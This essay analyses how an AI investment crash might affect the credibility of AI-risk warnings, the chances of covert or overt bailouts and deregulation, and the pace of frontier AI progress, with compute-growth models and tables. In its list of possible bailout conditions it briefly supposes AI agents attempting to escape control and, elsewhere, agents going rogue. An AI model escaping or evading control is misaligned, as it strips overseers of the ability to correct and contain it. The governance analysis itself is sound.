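*If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, an October 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether a crash should alter people's views on AGI. One reply distinguished between money as an input and money as an indicator. Money pays for training, so a crash could delay AGI. It also shows what investors believe, and they might know something others do not. The fear that a crash would discredit warnings about advanced AI concerns money as an indicator.

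The same reply pointed out that prices could collapse because of export controls on rare earths, trouble at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC or one struggling company's decision to leave the field. None of these would reveal much about what AI can do. Anyone who treats a crash as evidence against AGI should also have treated the boom as evidence for it.

How much a crash should raise someone's estimate of the chance that AI progress has stalled depends on what caused the crash. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the estimate starts at 20%. If a crash is twice as likely when progress has stalled as when it has not, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 33%, which still leaves a 67% chance that AI is advancing. If the crash plainly followed a rise in interest rates, it would have been about equally likely either way, and the estimate should stay near 20%.

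Yarrow Bouchard thought a crash would be much stronger evidence. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from December 2025, Bouchard called a crash a "strong signal" that optimism about AI's abilities was misplaced, and feared that believers would reinterpret their old predictions or postpone them. Replying to critics, Bouchard argued that a computer that cannot play chess at all is surely far from AGI, even though one that plays well may be far from it too. Investors were paying for better office software and customer service, Bouchard reasoned, and if AI could not deliver even those, AGI must likewise be a long way off.

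The reasoning is sound if a crash happens because customers find AI useless. Bouchard assumed this, but the revenue figures for 2026 make the assumption hard to defend. Another commenter argued that safety work would still be justified after some bad news. In a survey that Bouchard cited, 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The commenter said that many of them could still see a chance of 10% or more, which would be enough to justify preparing.

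Lawmakers are unlikely to weigh the evidence so carefully, and some critics of the industry already want them to reject the warnings. In spring 2026 Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, argued in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that the danger came from people overestimating AI. He criticised Senator Sanders for warning that AI could replace 97 million jobs, a figure Sanders's staff had produced with ChatGPT's help, and for meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Scherer wants policymakers to reject predictions of mass unemployment and extinction because he thinks they help inflate the bubble.

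Many people would find this more persuasive after losing money. But Scherer also says a crash is likely even if AI transforms the economy, as long as it does so more slowly than markets expect. A crash would therefore not prove him right about the technology. Some of his evidence is also dated. He cites a 2025 study in which programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI, but they were using much weaker models than those of late 2026.

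### GPT-5 and the market falls of 2026

The clearest case of warnings losing credibility came without a crash. Altman had promoted GPT-5 extravagantly, and many people expected a big step towards AGI. When OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, technical bugs and the sudden removal of older models overshadowed its record test scores. In *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash*, published in the Los Angeles Times two weeks later, Hiltzik (2025) wrote that the perception of AI as a growing threat to humanity "came to a screeching halt" on the day of the release.

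White House officials drew the same conclusion. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter article about interviews for MIT Technology Review, quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". This was close to what Todd had predicted, though a disappointing product set it off.

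The 20 people interviewed, who study or campaign on AI safety and governance, had not changed their minds about the danger, though most had slightly longer timelines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough for many people to work on it. But the public had heard the shorter forecasts. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus warns of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation", in which nobody listens when true AGI arrives.

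The setback was smaller and shorter than Todd had feared. California passed SB 53, the first major American AI safety law, in September 2025. At the start of 2026, in *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, Hashim expected talk of an AI slowdown to be "firmly put to bed" by the end of the year. Hashim was right, because by autumn AI systems had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But AI companies had kept increasing their spending throughout, which paid for the better models that ended that talk. After an investment bust, warnings might take longer to regain credibility.

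AI shares fell in autumn 2026 while the models were impressing people. At first the warnings themselves unsettled investors. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq dropped 147 points on a Monday in September after AI executives asked for slower development. At the end of October, Rapley's *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic* (2026) described investors who still believed in the technology's potential but wanted something concrete for their money. Croucher saw November's larger fall as a judgement on how companies finance AI, at a time when the US government was paying nearly 5% to borrow for ten years.

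Most attacks on the warnings that autumn used other arguments. Trump largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes online claims that the warnings were a "psyop", a paid campaign to mislead the public. *Time is running out for the AI house of cards* (Howell, 2026) came closer to the argument Todd feared, treating the executives' warnings as a sign that their companies were in financial trouble. Howell wrote this in September, and a real crash would have made it more convincing.

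The warnings had also changed since 2024, when they were mostly forecasts. By November 2026 advocates could point to events, including a breach involving OpenAI at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pandey reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A fall in share prices is no reason to doubt that these events happened. Democrats also kept planning AI bills while the market fell.

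A 10% fall in a week is a mild test, however, and share prices began to recover the following Monday. A long slump that began with missed revenue targets or a failed model would be much easier to blame on the technology. Mathematical proofs might not help much then, since a critic could accept them all and still say that AI is unprofitable. Further progress may also be hard to see. One reader of Leicht pointed out that once models can do a task that takes an expert a day, most people will barely notice when they can do one that takes two days.

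Todd has since noted that companies now borrow more of what they spend on compute, and spend more relative to their revenues, than when he first wrote. A fall in share prices is therefore more likely to cut investment than it was in 2024. Less investment would delay the models that could restore belief in AI's power, and the people warning about those models might have to wait longer to be taken seriously.

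## The case that a crash would bring rescue and deregulation

Even lawmakers who still believed the warnings might respond to a crash by trying to save the AI industry. They could lend it money or remove rules that cost it money. Some people would welcome that, while others expect it and hope to prevent it. The companies might gain more from the policy window than their critics would.

### Why a government might help AI companies

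The first argument for a rescue is national security. If AI will matter to armies and economies as much as its developers say, a country that lets its leading AI companies fail could lose its lead to a rival. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim as saying that if beating China is existential, public money and bailouts "seem like the natural endpoint". Many American politicians do see beating China as existential.

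Leicht makes a more moderate case in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*. He thinks the United States and its allies need American companies to stay at the frontier, and that governments should take on some of the risk of building AI infrastructure. He argues that without political help, American AI would slow down or move to other countries, including rivals. He wants support for the whole industry, but does not want taxpayers to carry the risks of OpenAI's business strategy.

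Lost capacity could also be slow to rebuild. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the White House in October 2025 that important grid equipment often took more than two years to arrive and that one Midwestern power line had taken 13 years to complete. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. OpenAI's own building plans would need about a fifth of the country's existing workers in some skilled trades. Lehane was asking for faster construction, not a rescue, but the same delays would make it hard to recover the lost time if a slump stopped construction for two years.

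Supporters of deregulation can also argue that a rule companies can afford in a boom could lead to job losses in a slump. A company with plenty of investors' money can pay for safety tests, insurance and lawyers without cutting anything else, but one short of cash may lay people off or cancel a data centre to pay for them. Lawmakers might therefore decide to postpone the rule. US regulators loosened rules for telecom companies after the crash of 2000 for partly similar reasons.

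### The "backstop" episode

OpenAI's requests to the government came during the boom. Lehane's letter of 27 October 2025 went to Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It contained three requests that matter here:

- Congress should extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, AI data centres and grid equipment.
- The government should offer grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers, especially where China distorts the market, as in copper and rare earths.
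- Companies that worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, should get protection from liability, including exemption from state laws on frontier model safety.

On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that the federal government could "backstop" the company's investments in data centres. A backstop is a promise to cover losses. If the government guarantees a loan, the lender charges less interest because it will be repaid even if the borrower defaults. The borrower benefits immediately, but taxpayers pay only if there is a default.

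Friar soon withdrew the suggestion, saying that the word had "muddied the point". The next day Altman denied that OpenAI wanted a bailout, and David Sacks ruled one out. Sacks wrote that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place." A day later, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025), unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider the idea.

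In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) on 18 November, Elizabeth Warren asked Sacks and Kratsios what support they planned for AI companies, whom they had met about it, and how taxpayers would share in any gains. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of the year, more than three times its revenue. Warren suspected that the company was tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that Washington would have to rescue it.

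Warren also wrote that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its data centres. Lehane had asked for those for manufacturers, although the tax credit would have covered data centres directly. Leicht complained that after Friar's remark, critics treated even sensible proposals as requests for a bailout. The complaint is partly fair, but a company that plans to buy huge amounts of equipment benefits when taxpayers make that equipment cheaper.

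Within weeks of Friar's remark, Sacks warned that AI-related investment made up half of US economic growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he wrote. "We can't afford to go backwards." He had earlier ruled out saving a single company, which is compatible with worrying about the whole industry. But one company's failure may be hard to separate from the industry's. Leicht doubts that OpenAI could fail without bringing down much of the industry, since so many companies have signed deals with it and investors treat it as a symbol of AI.

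### How an exemption can work as a bailout

Scherer, the critic of AI warnings at the Open Markets Institute, studied these statements in a longer work for the institute, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (2026). He borrows a distinction the law professor Cheryl Block drew in 1991. In an overt bailout, the government openly gives a failing company money, loans or guarantees. In a covert bailout, it relieves the company of taxes or other legal obligations, or protects it from competition. Officials can often arrange a covert bailout without a vote in Congress, and few voters notice.

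An exemption from a rule can be worth as much as cash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs a company $1 billion a year and its investors require a return of 10%. If the government removes the rule permanently, the company's value rises by $1 billion ÷ 0.10, or $10 billion. A cheque for $10 billion would raise its value by the same amount, but Congress would have to appropriate the money. A company about to run out of cash would still much prefer the cheque.

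How much a struggling developer would gain from deregulation depends on the rule. Safety tests on a few frontier models probably cost little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on data centres, so dropping the tests would not save a developer from bankruptcy. Limits on liability could be worth far more, because one large claim could ruin a weak company and lenders know it. A government could still drop safety tests in a crash, because doing so would cost it nothing and make it appear to be acting.

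Scherer's best example of a covert bailout is the first response to the savings and loan crisis. Savings and loans were American lenders that took deposits and made home loans. When interest rates soared around 1980, many faced failure. Congress gave them tax breaks in 1981, and the Reagan administration loosened the rules on how they could invest. The lenders made riskier loans, some of them fraudulent, and many lenders failed in the late 1980s. Congress then funded an overt rescue that had cost taxpayers $160 billion by 1995.

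Relief from the rules had increased the danger they were meant to control. Something similar could happen in AI. A developer close to bankruptcy, with little left to lose, might release a risky model early in the hope of saving the company. Fewer tests would make this easier.

A rescue can also happen within days. Regulators took over Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies, on a Friday in March 2023. By Sunday evening, after pressure from wealthy customers, they had agreed to protect every deposit, including those above the insured limit of $250,000. Scherer counts this as a covert bailout too, and estimates its cost at $20 billion. Campaigners could miss such a decision if they need months to agree on their demands.

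### Offers of support in 2026

No overt bailout of a frontier developer followed the backstop episode, but for a time it looked as though Nvidia might guarantee OpenAI's debt. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reported in July that the debt would pay for a huge campus in Ohio and that Nvidia was also considering $350 billion of financing for chips. A private guarantee would spare taxpayers at first, but trouble at OpenAI could then spread to Nvidia, whose failure a government would find much harder to accept.

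Some support could arrive automatically, because state guaranty funds pay policyholders' claims when a life insurer fails. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that private credit companies own many AI-related assets, and that their parent companies often own life insurers that hold risky loans. Guaranty fund payments would protect pensioners and, indirectly, the people who financed the boom. They would not give a developer money to train its next model, so a rescue of this kind could coincide with a slowdown in frontier AI.

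In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue that a covert bailout had begun by November 2026. That summer, the Securities and Exchange Commission had in effect exempted some data-centre debt from important rules, which made it easier to package and resell. On 12 November, while investors were selling AI shares, the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. The White House described this as an update of old rules, but Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer think the purpose was to protect developers from claims over incidents such as the Hugging Face breach.

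Their main target was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up approval of large energy projects. Congress passed the bill on 1 December. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called it a major boost to the AI boom. The House vote of 249–176 crossed party lines, as Boudreaux (2026) describes in *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*.

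The bill is a doubtful example of a bailout in Block's sense, which requires a company in trouble. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September, before November's market fall, and it also makes data centres pay more. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to power lines over ten years, some $35 billion more than under existing policy. Companies desperate for power may think faster approval is worth the higher payments, but that makes the bill an ordinary bargain with a growing industry.

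The proposed limits on cyber liability fit the idea better in both timing and effect. They would also matter more for frontier AI governance, because they would weaken the liability that Ellen's plan relies on. Limits might encourage companies to report incidents they would otherwise hide, but a government could protect honest reporting without excusing companies from liability for the harm.

It is harder to show that falling prices caused any of this, because Trump had opposed strict rules while the industry was booming. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a White House event on 29 September at which he promised never to hold back AI's growth. He and the companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of their technology. In November he again warned against rules that would "stifle"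 AI (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). The market fall may have given him another argument for a policy he already had.

### Scherer's replies

Past recipients of bailouts have usually made two kinds of argument, according to Scherer. Arguments from importance say that other people would suffer if the company failed. Arguments from worthiness say that the company deserves help, either because it is sound and only short of cash or because it is the innocent victim of an outside event. He expects AI companies to use both, and answers them in advance:

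| Argument for a bailout | Type | Scherer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The country must beat China | Importance | Generative AI makes too many errors for war; fund useful military research directly |
| AI is too big to fail | Importance | The boom took resources from the rest of the economy, and a bailout would prolong that |
| Failures would spread | Importance | Technology companies do not hold people's deposits and can go through normal bankruptcy |
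| Workers would lose their jobs | Importance | Nvidia and Alphabet together employ fewer people than General Motors did in 2008 |
| Innovation would stop | Importance | Publicly funded researchers laid the foundations of the internet and neural networks |
| The companies are only short of cash | Worthiness | Bankruptcy law already lets sound companies restructure, and AI chips lose value quickly |
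| Nobody could have foreseen the crash | Worthiness | The companies created the expectations that they failed to meet |

The most useful reply concerns bankruptcy, in which a company can keep operating while a court protects it from creditors and reorganises its debts. Shareholders may lose everything, but the engineers, data centres and models do not disappear. Anyone who wants to preserve American AI capacity therefore has to explain why the government should also protect the current owners.

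Bankruptcy raises a safety problem that Scherer does not discuss. A developer's most valuable assets could include its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Creditors would want the highest price for them, and the highest bidder might be careless or hostile. The government could block some foreign buyers on security grounds, but it would need a plan for domestic ones.

The reply on China is the weakest. Scherer wrote in the spring of 2026 that generative AI broke down on even moderately complex tasks, but models solved famous mathematical problems that autumn. He also notes that American forces in the Iran War used a system that ranks targets with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and that the system may have played a role in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school that killed 168 people. This is a reason for caution about military AI, but a military that already uses a developer's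 models to choose targets will probably want that developer to survive.

Estimates of the recession risk depend heavily on how AI's contribution to growth is measured. Ramzanali credits AI-related investment with almost all US growth in early 2025, while Scherer cites later data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to the economy that year. Part of the difference probably comes from imported chips, which statisticians count as investment but subtract as imports when calculating GDP. Even if Sacks was right about the danger of a recession, Congress could support workers and other businesses without supporting AI companies.

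Scherer worries most about a "lucky recession". If a war, tariffs or a crypto crash caused the downturn, AI companies could say with some justification that they were not to blame, and politicians might present aid to them as a way to revive the economy. The airlines were in this position after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress gave them $15 billion, although many had already been struggling for years. Four large airlines still filed for bankruptcy within four years.

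### Why a bailout may not come

Leicht, who is more sympathetic to the industry than Scherer, also doubts that it would get an overt bailout. He gives three reasons.

Governments rescue companies that provide jobs in politically important places or have strategic value, and a high share price is not enough. The carmakers that Washington rescued in 2009 employed many voters in Michigan. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, which is rarely competitive in presidential elections. The case for rescuing it would therefore rest on strategic value, for which Leicht's precedent is Lockheed, a heavily indebted defence company that Washington rescued in 1971.

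Congress gave Lockheed $250 million in loan guarantees, worth about $1.9 billion in 2026 money, because it thought the country could not do without its largest defence contractor. A year earlier, Congress had refused to save the Penn Central railroad, even though President Nixon and the Federal Reserve supported a rescue and its failure threatened tens of thousands of jobs. Penn Central went bankrupt, and Congress then set up Amtrak, a publicly funded passenger railway. The comparison suggests that a defence argument can win a rescue even when an argument about jobs would not.

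Leicht thinks a crash would damage AI companies' version of the defence argument, because people would ask why a technology so important to the nation had missed its revenue targets. Lockheed did not have this problem, because the government already knew what its aircraft could do. Leicht wrote a few weeks after Friar's remark, and by late 2026 frontier developers were closer to Lockheed's position. If high interest rates or excessive debt caused the crash, officials could still believe in the technology.

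Much of the money in the AI boom is promised spending on data centres and chips, which companies could cancel before anything is built. Other businesses could use the finished data centres and hire the staff, although at lower prices, whereas a car factory is much harder to convert. This answers part of the argument about lost capacity, but the cancelled projects would still be lost, along with the years spent getting permits and grid connections for them.

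AI was unpopular when Leicht wrote, and he thought a bailout could become a liability for any White House that delivered one. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that the Obama administration suffered because voters thought it had saved bankers and abandoned everyone else, so they want Democrats to reject any rescue of AI companies and hold the companies' executives responsible. From January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, an overt bailout that required a new law would need some of their votes.

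All three reasons apply better to overt bailouts than to covert ones. An agency that delays a rule does not have to explain why OpenAI matters more than a railroad, and few voters will hear about the delay. Leicht also thinks OpenAI gains from looking too big to fail even if nobody saves it, because lenders feel safer and politicians hesitate to withdraw their support if that might set off a market crash. Deregulation is therefore the more likely danger for supporters of frontier AI rules.

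### What a government could ask for in return

A rescue could also help frontier AI governance. A company that needs public money can't easily refuse conditions, and the government can write them into a loan agreement without waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry. Leicht mentions the subsidies in Britain's 1773 rescue of the East India Company, but Parliament also limited the company's dividends and supervised its rule in India more closely.

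For a frontier developer, the conditions could include:

- outside tests before it releases a model or uses one widely inside the company
- a limit on the compute it may use for training until government evaluators approve its safeguards
- strong security for model weights, and government consent before anyone sells them
- prompt reports of security incidents and of attempts by AI agents to escape control
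- a ban on spending public money on lobbying, dividends or bonuses
- a special government share that carries a veto over decisions such as moving work abroad

The government could pay in instalments and stop if the company broke its promises, which would be quicker than suing. The September accord on reviews could serve as a first draft of the terms, with penalties added.

Past governments have often asked for very little in return for rescuing companies. Airline executives only had to go without pay rises for two years after 2001, and the 2008 bank rescue let executives keep their existing severance deals. One reason is that governments were acting in haste, and another is that a threat to let a company fail works only if the company believes it. The more officials insist that an AI developer is vital to national security, the less reason the developer has to accept conditions that would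 slow it down. A government worried about China would probably find it easier to demand better security than a limit on compute.

Public ownership could give the government influence before a crash. In June 2026 Trump said that Washington might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed public fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic stayed out, and Senator Sanders wanted the government to go further. In October Trump was still saying only that he "might" take stakes, and in the same interview he threatened penalties over AI agents that go rogue (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

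Shares in an AI company would give the government votes and information, but also a financial reason to avoid rules that reduced profits. If the company got into trouble, the government could defend a bailout as protecting the public's investment. Safety conditions would be more reliable if an agency with no interest in the share price enforced them.

Bailout conditions also have gaps that a law would not. They bind only the companies that accept help, which will tend to be the weakest, so a rich competitor can keep training larger models without restriction. They usually end when the company repays the money. A covert bailout, such as an agency dropping a rule for all companies, may carry no conditions at all because it involves no contract.

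Lehane's proposal on state laws was an exception, because it would have exempted only companies that worked with CAISI. As OpenAI framed it, a company could have escaped laws such as California's SB 53 simply by joining a voluntary programme. Congress could make the terms much stricter by requiring companies to pass CAISI's tests and ending the exemption for any that failed.

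## Would less investment slow frontier AI?

Laws and bailout conditions take time to write. People who hope to use a crash to advance AI governance expect it to provide that time, because developers short of money would improve their models more slowly. A long investment bust would very probably slow frontier AI, but how much is uncertain. Under defensible assumptions, a milestone now two years away could be delayed by anywhere from a few months to six years or more.

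### How money becomes capability

Developers get better models by using more compute and by using it more efficiently, with better algorithms and training data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho defines "effective compute" as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach some level of capability, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute without adding chips.

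Training compute depends on how much a developer spends and how much computing each dollar buys. Effective compute therefore grows by the product of three yearly factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in chip performance per dollar × growth in software efficiency

Suppose the factors are 2.8, 1.35 and 3, so effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. If spending stops growing, its factor falls from 2.8 to 1 and effective compute grows about 4-fold a year. Progress slows proportionally less than this, because each doubling of effective compute seems to bring a roughly similar improvement. The pace of progress therefore depends on the logarithm of the growth factor, and would fall to ln 4.05 ÷ ln 11.34, or about 58%, of its old level. A milestone that was two years away would take about three and a half years.

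Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The product of the two, 5.2, is close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020.

The software factor is much harder to measure, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used and models soon reach the top score on most tests. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found only about 1.6 when model size and training data stayed the same.

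The table combines Epoch AI's figures for cost and chips with four possible rates of software progress. In the last column, spending halves immediately and stays at that level.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute now | Growth if spending is flat | Time to a milestone now two years away, flat spending | Time to the same milestone, halved spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
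| 2× | 10× | 3× | 4.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 3× | 16× | 4.5× | 3.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 10× | 52× | 15× | 2.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 50× | 261× | 75× | 2.6 years | 2.7 years |

Spending matters less when software improves quickly. At Ho's best guess, flat spending would delay the milestone by about 11 months. Halving the budget would add only three more months, because most of the delay comes from losing the 3.5-fold annual growth.

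### If software progress also needs compute

With less compute, researchers would probably improve software more slowly, since they need compute to test their ideas, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. The table does not include this slowdown.

Whitfill and his co-authors model this by writing the rate of software progress as dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute grows half as fast, so do software efficiency and AI progress as a whole.

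If spending stayed flat, compute would grow 1.49-fold a year, from better chips alone, instead of 5.2-fold. In this model, that cuts progress to about 24% of its old pace. The milestone that would have taken two years would then take about eight, or ten if spending halved. The slowdown would take full effect gradually, because researchers would still have earlier discoveries to exploit.

When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for the number of researchers, halving the growth of compute reduced progress by about 45% instead of 50%. By their estimates, the milestone would take about six years under flat spending if the research staff kept growing by 60% a year. But a company that stopped buying more compute would probably slow its hiring too.

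They tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same methods but different amounts of compute. Capability rose with compute about as the model predicts (an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But this test shows only that more compute helps when the software stays the same. It provides little evidence about how much compute researchers need to improve the software.

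*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives another reason to expect a longer delay. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as models get larger. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6 times less compute than an older design at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, developers would lose some of these gains.

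Ho thinks compute is probably a serious bottleneck, but points out that this study extrapolates from very small experiments. He also wrote in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The true delay from flat spending therefore probably falls between the table's figures and the eight-year result.

### Published estimates

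In 2024, Todd estimated that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his timelines, but this was a personal judgement, and he didn't specify how spending would change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that weak revenue could lead companies to cut investment sharply, leaving progress more dependent on better algorithms. It doesn't estimate how much this would change timelines.

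The most detailed newer forecast concerns AI agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues then asked how time horizons would change if OpenAI's compute followed the company's own spending projections, under which growth slows after about 2028.

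| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if extra compute brings diminishing returns | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Distant milestones are delayed the most, because more of the work towards them falls in the slow period. The paper presents the scenario as illustrative, and its model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute.

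OpenAI's projection did not involve a crash. Growth may slow even without one, in which case a crash would add less delay. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs baseline in which AI investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or only about 16% a year. If developers' spending would otherwise have grown at that rate, and software improves threefold a year regardless of compute, flat spending would delay a milestone otherwise two years away by two or three months, and halved spending would delay it by about eight months.

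Larger computing projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds a year between deciding to build a data centre and finishing it. Frontier developers could avoid a slowdown for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. Because these limits would slow growth over time, a crash next year would interrupt faster growth than a crash in 2030.

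### Falling share prices and falling investment

A fall in share prices delays AI only if it reduces spending, and the falls of late October 2026 left spending plans almost unchanged. Five technology companies planned to spend as much as $828 billion, and fears about those plans helped wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*.

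Even an investment bust would take time to affect frontier models. One of Todd's readers had feared a spiral in which lower investment led to weaker models, which then reduced investment further. Todd replied that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so cuts might have little effect for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. This persuaded the reader that a spiral was less likely. Epoch AI currently estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, which supports Todd's timing.

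Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that lenders have already promised nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. They pay in about 16 instalments as the chips arrive, with some $24 billion due by summer 2027. The other $15.2 billion is for data centres at five sites. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, would cover much of the lenders' loss. Google gives similar support to the data-centre loans.

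A crash in early 2027 would therefore not automatically stop this project, but the next project would be more exposed. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for several developers by 2028, and most of that still needs lenders. Investors charged 8.5% interest on the part of the chip debt that Broadcom did not support, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest, partly because they are repaid after other lenders. If shares in Broadcom and Google fell too, lenders might find the two companies' promises less reassuring.

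Old chips also keep working when companies buy fewer new ones. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, and ignoring chips that wear out, the world's total stock is about 1.7 times the latest year's purchases. If spending on new chips stayed flat, the stock would still grow by almost 90% in the following year. If spending halved, it would grow by about 45%. This is much slower than before, but developers would still have more compute than at the time of the crash.

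### Cheap chips and unused fibre

A crash could also make existing compute cheaper. In the comments on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, one reader argued that developers can cut training and research quickly, but data centre owners need years of use to recover their costs. Cloud companies would then have too many chips and have to lower their prices. Ellen agreed that rents could fall close to the cost of power and staff, which would help developers survive until investors returned. If a developer's budget and the price of compute both halved, the developer could rent as much as before.

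A compute glut would help frontier developers most if other customers caused it. The five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their rivals and other businesses could free up a lot of compute by cutting back. But if the frontier developers cut their own orders, low prices would only partly make up for their smaller budgets.

Supporters of this argument often cite the telecom crash. In the 1990s, companies laid much more fibre-optic cable than they could use. Several went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and WorldCom's failure in 2002 was the largest corporate bankruptcy up to that time. The cable stayed in the ground, some of it as "dark fibre" that carried no traffic. New owners bought it from the failed companies, and online shops, video streaming and cloud computing later depended on cheap connections. Takshashila Institution's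 *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) predicts that AI infrastructure will similarly outlast the companies that paid for it.

In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar doubts this because AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, while much of the fibre from the 1990s is still in use. He predicts that two-year-old chips would be nearly worthless in a crash. At current rates of improvement, a dollar spent on new chips buys 3.3 times as much performance after three years. But if nobody could afford new chips, old ones would stay competitive for longer.

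Prices in 2026 suggest that Kshirsagar is too pessimistic about ageing chips, at least during a shortage. The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose about 30%, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre that xAI had opened in 2024 and part of a newer one. Demand for older chips would be less certain in a glut. The buildings and grid connections should last much longer than the chips, so companies could reuse them for new hardware once they had money again.

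The fibre precedent fits the use of AI better than frontier training. Internet companies could grow for years on existing cable, while developers have improved their largest models partly by building larger clusters of new chips. Cheap leftover compute could support many more users and experiments but still not be enough for a training run ten times larger than the last.

### Who would keep paying

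Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could keep funding AI with money from their other businesses, and one of them might take over a failed developer's staff and models. But the four companies' free cash flow has shrunk or disappeared, so they could maintain current spending more easily than keep increasing it.

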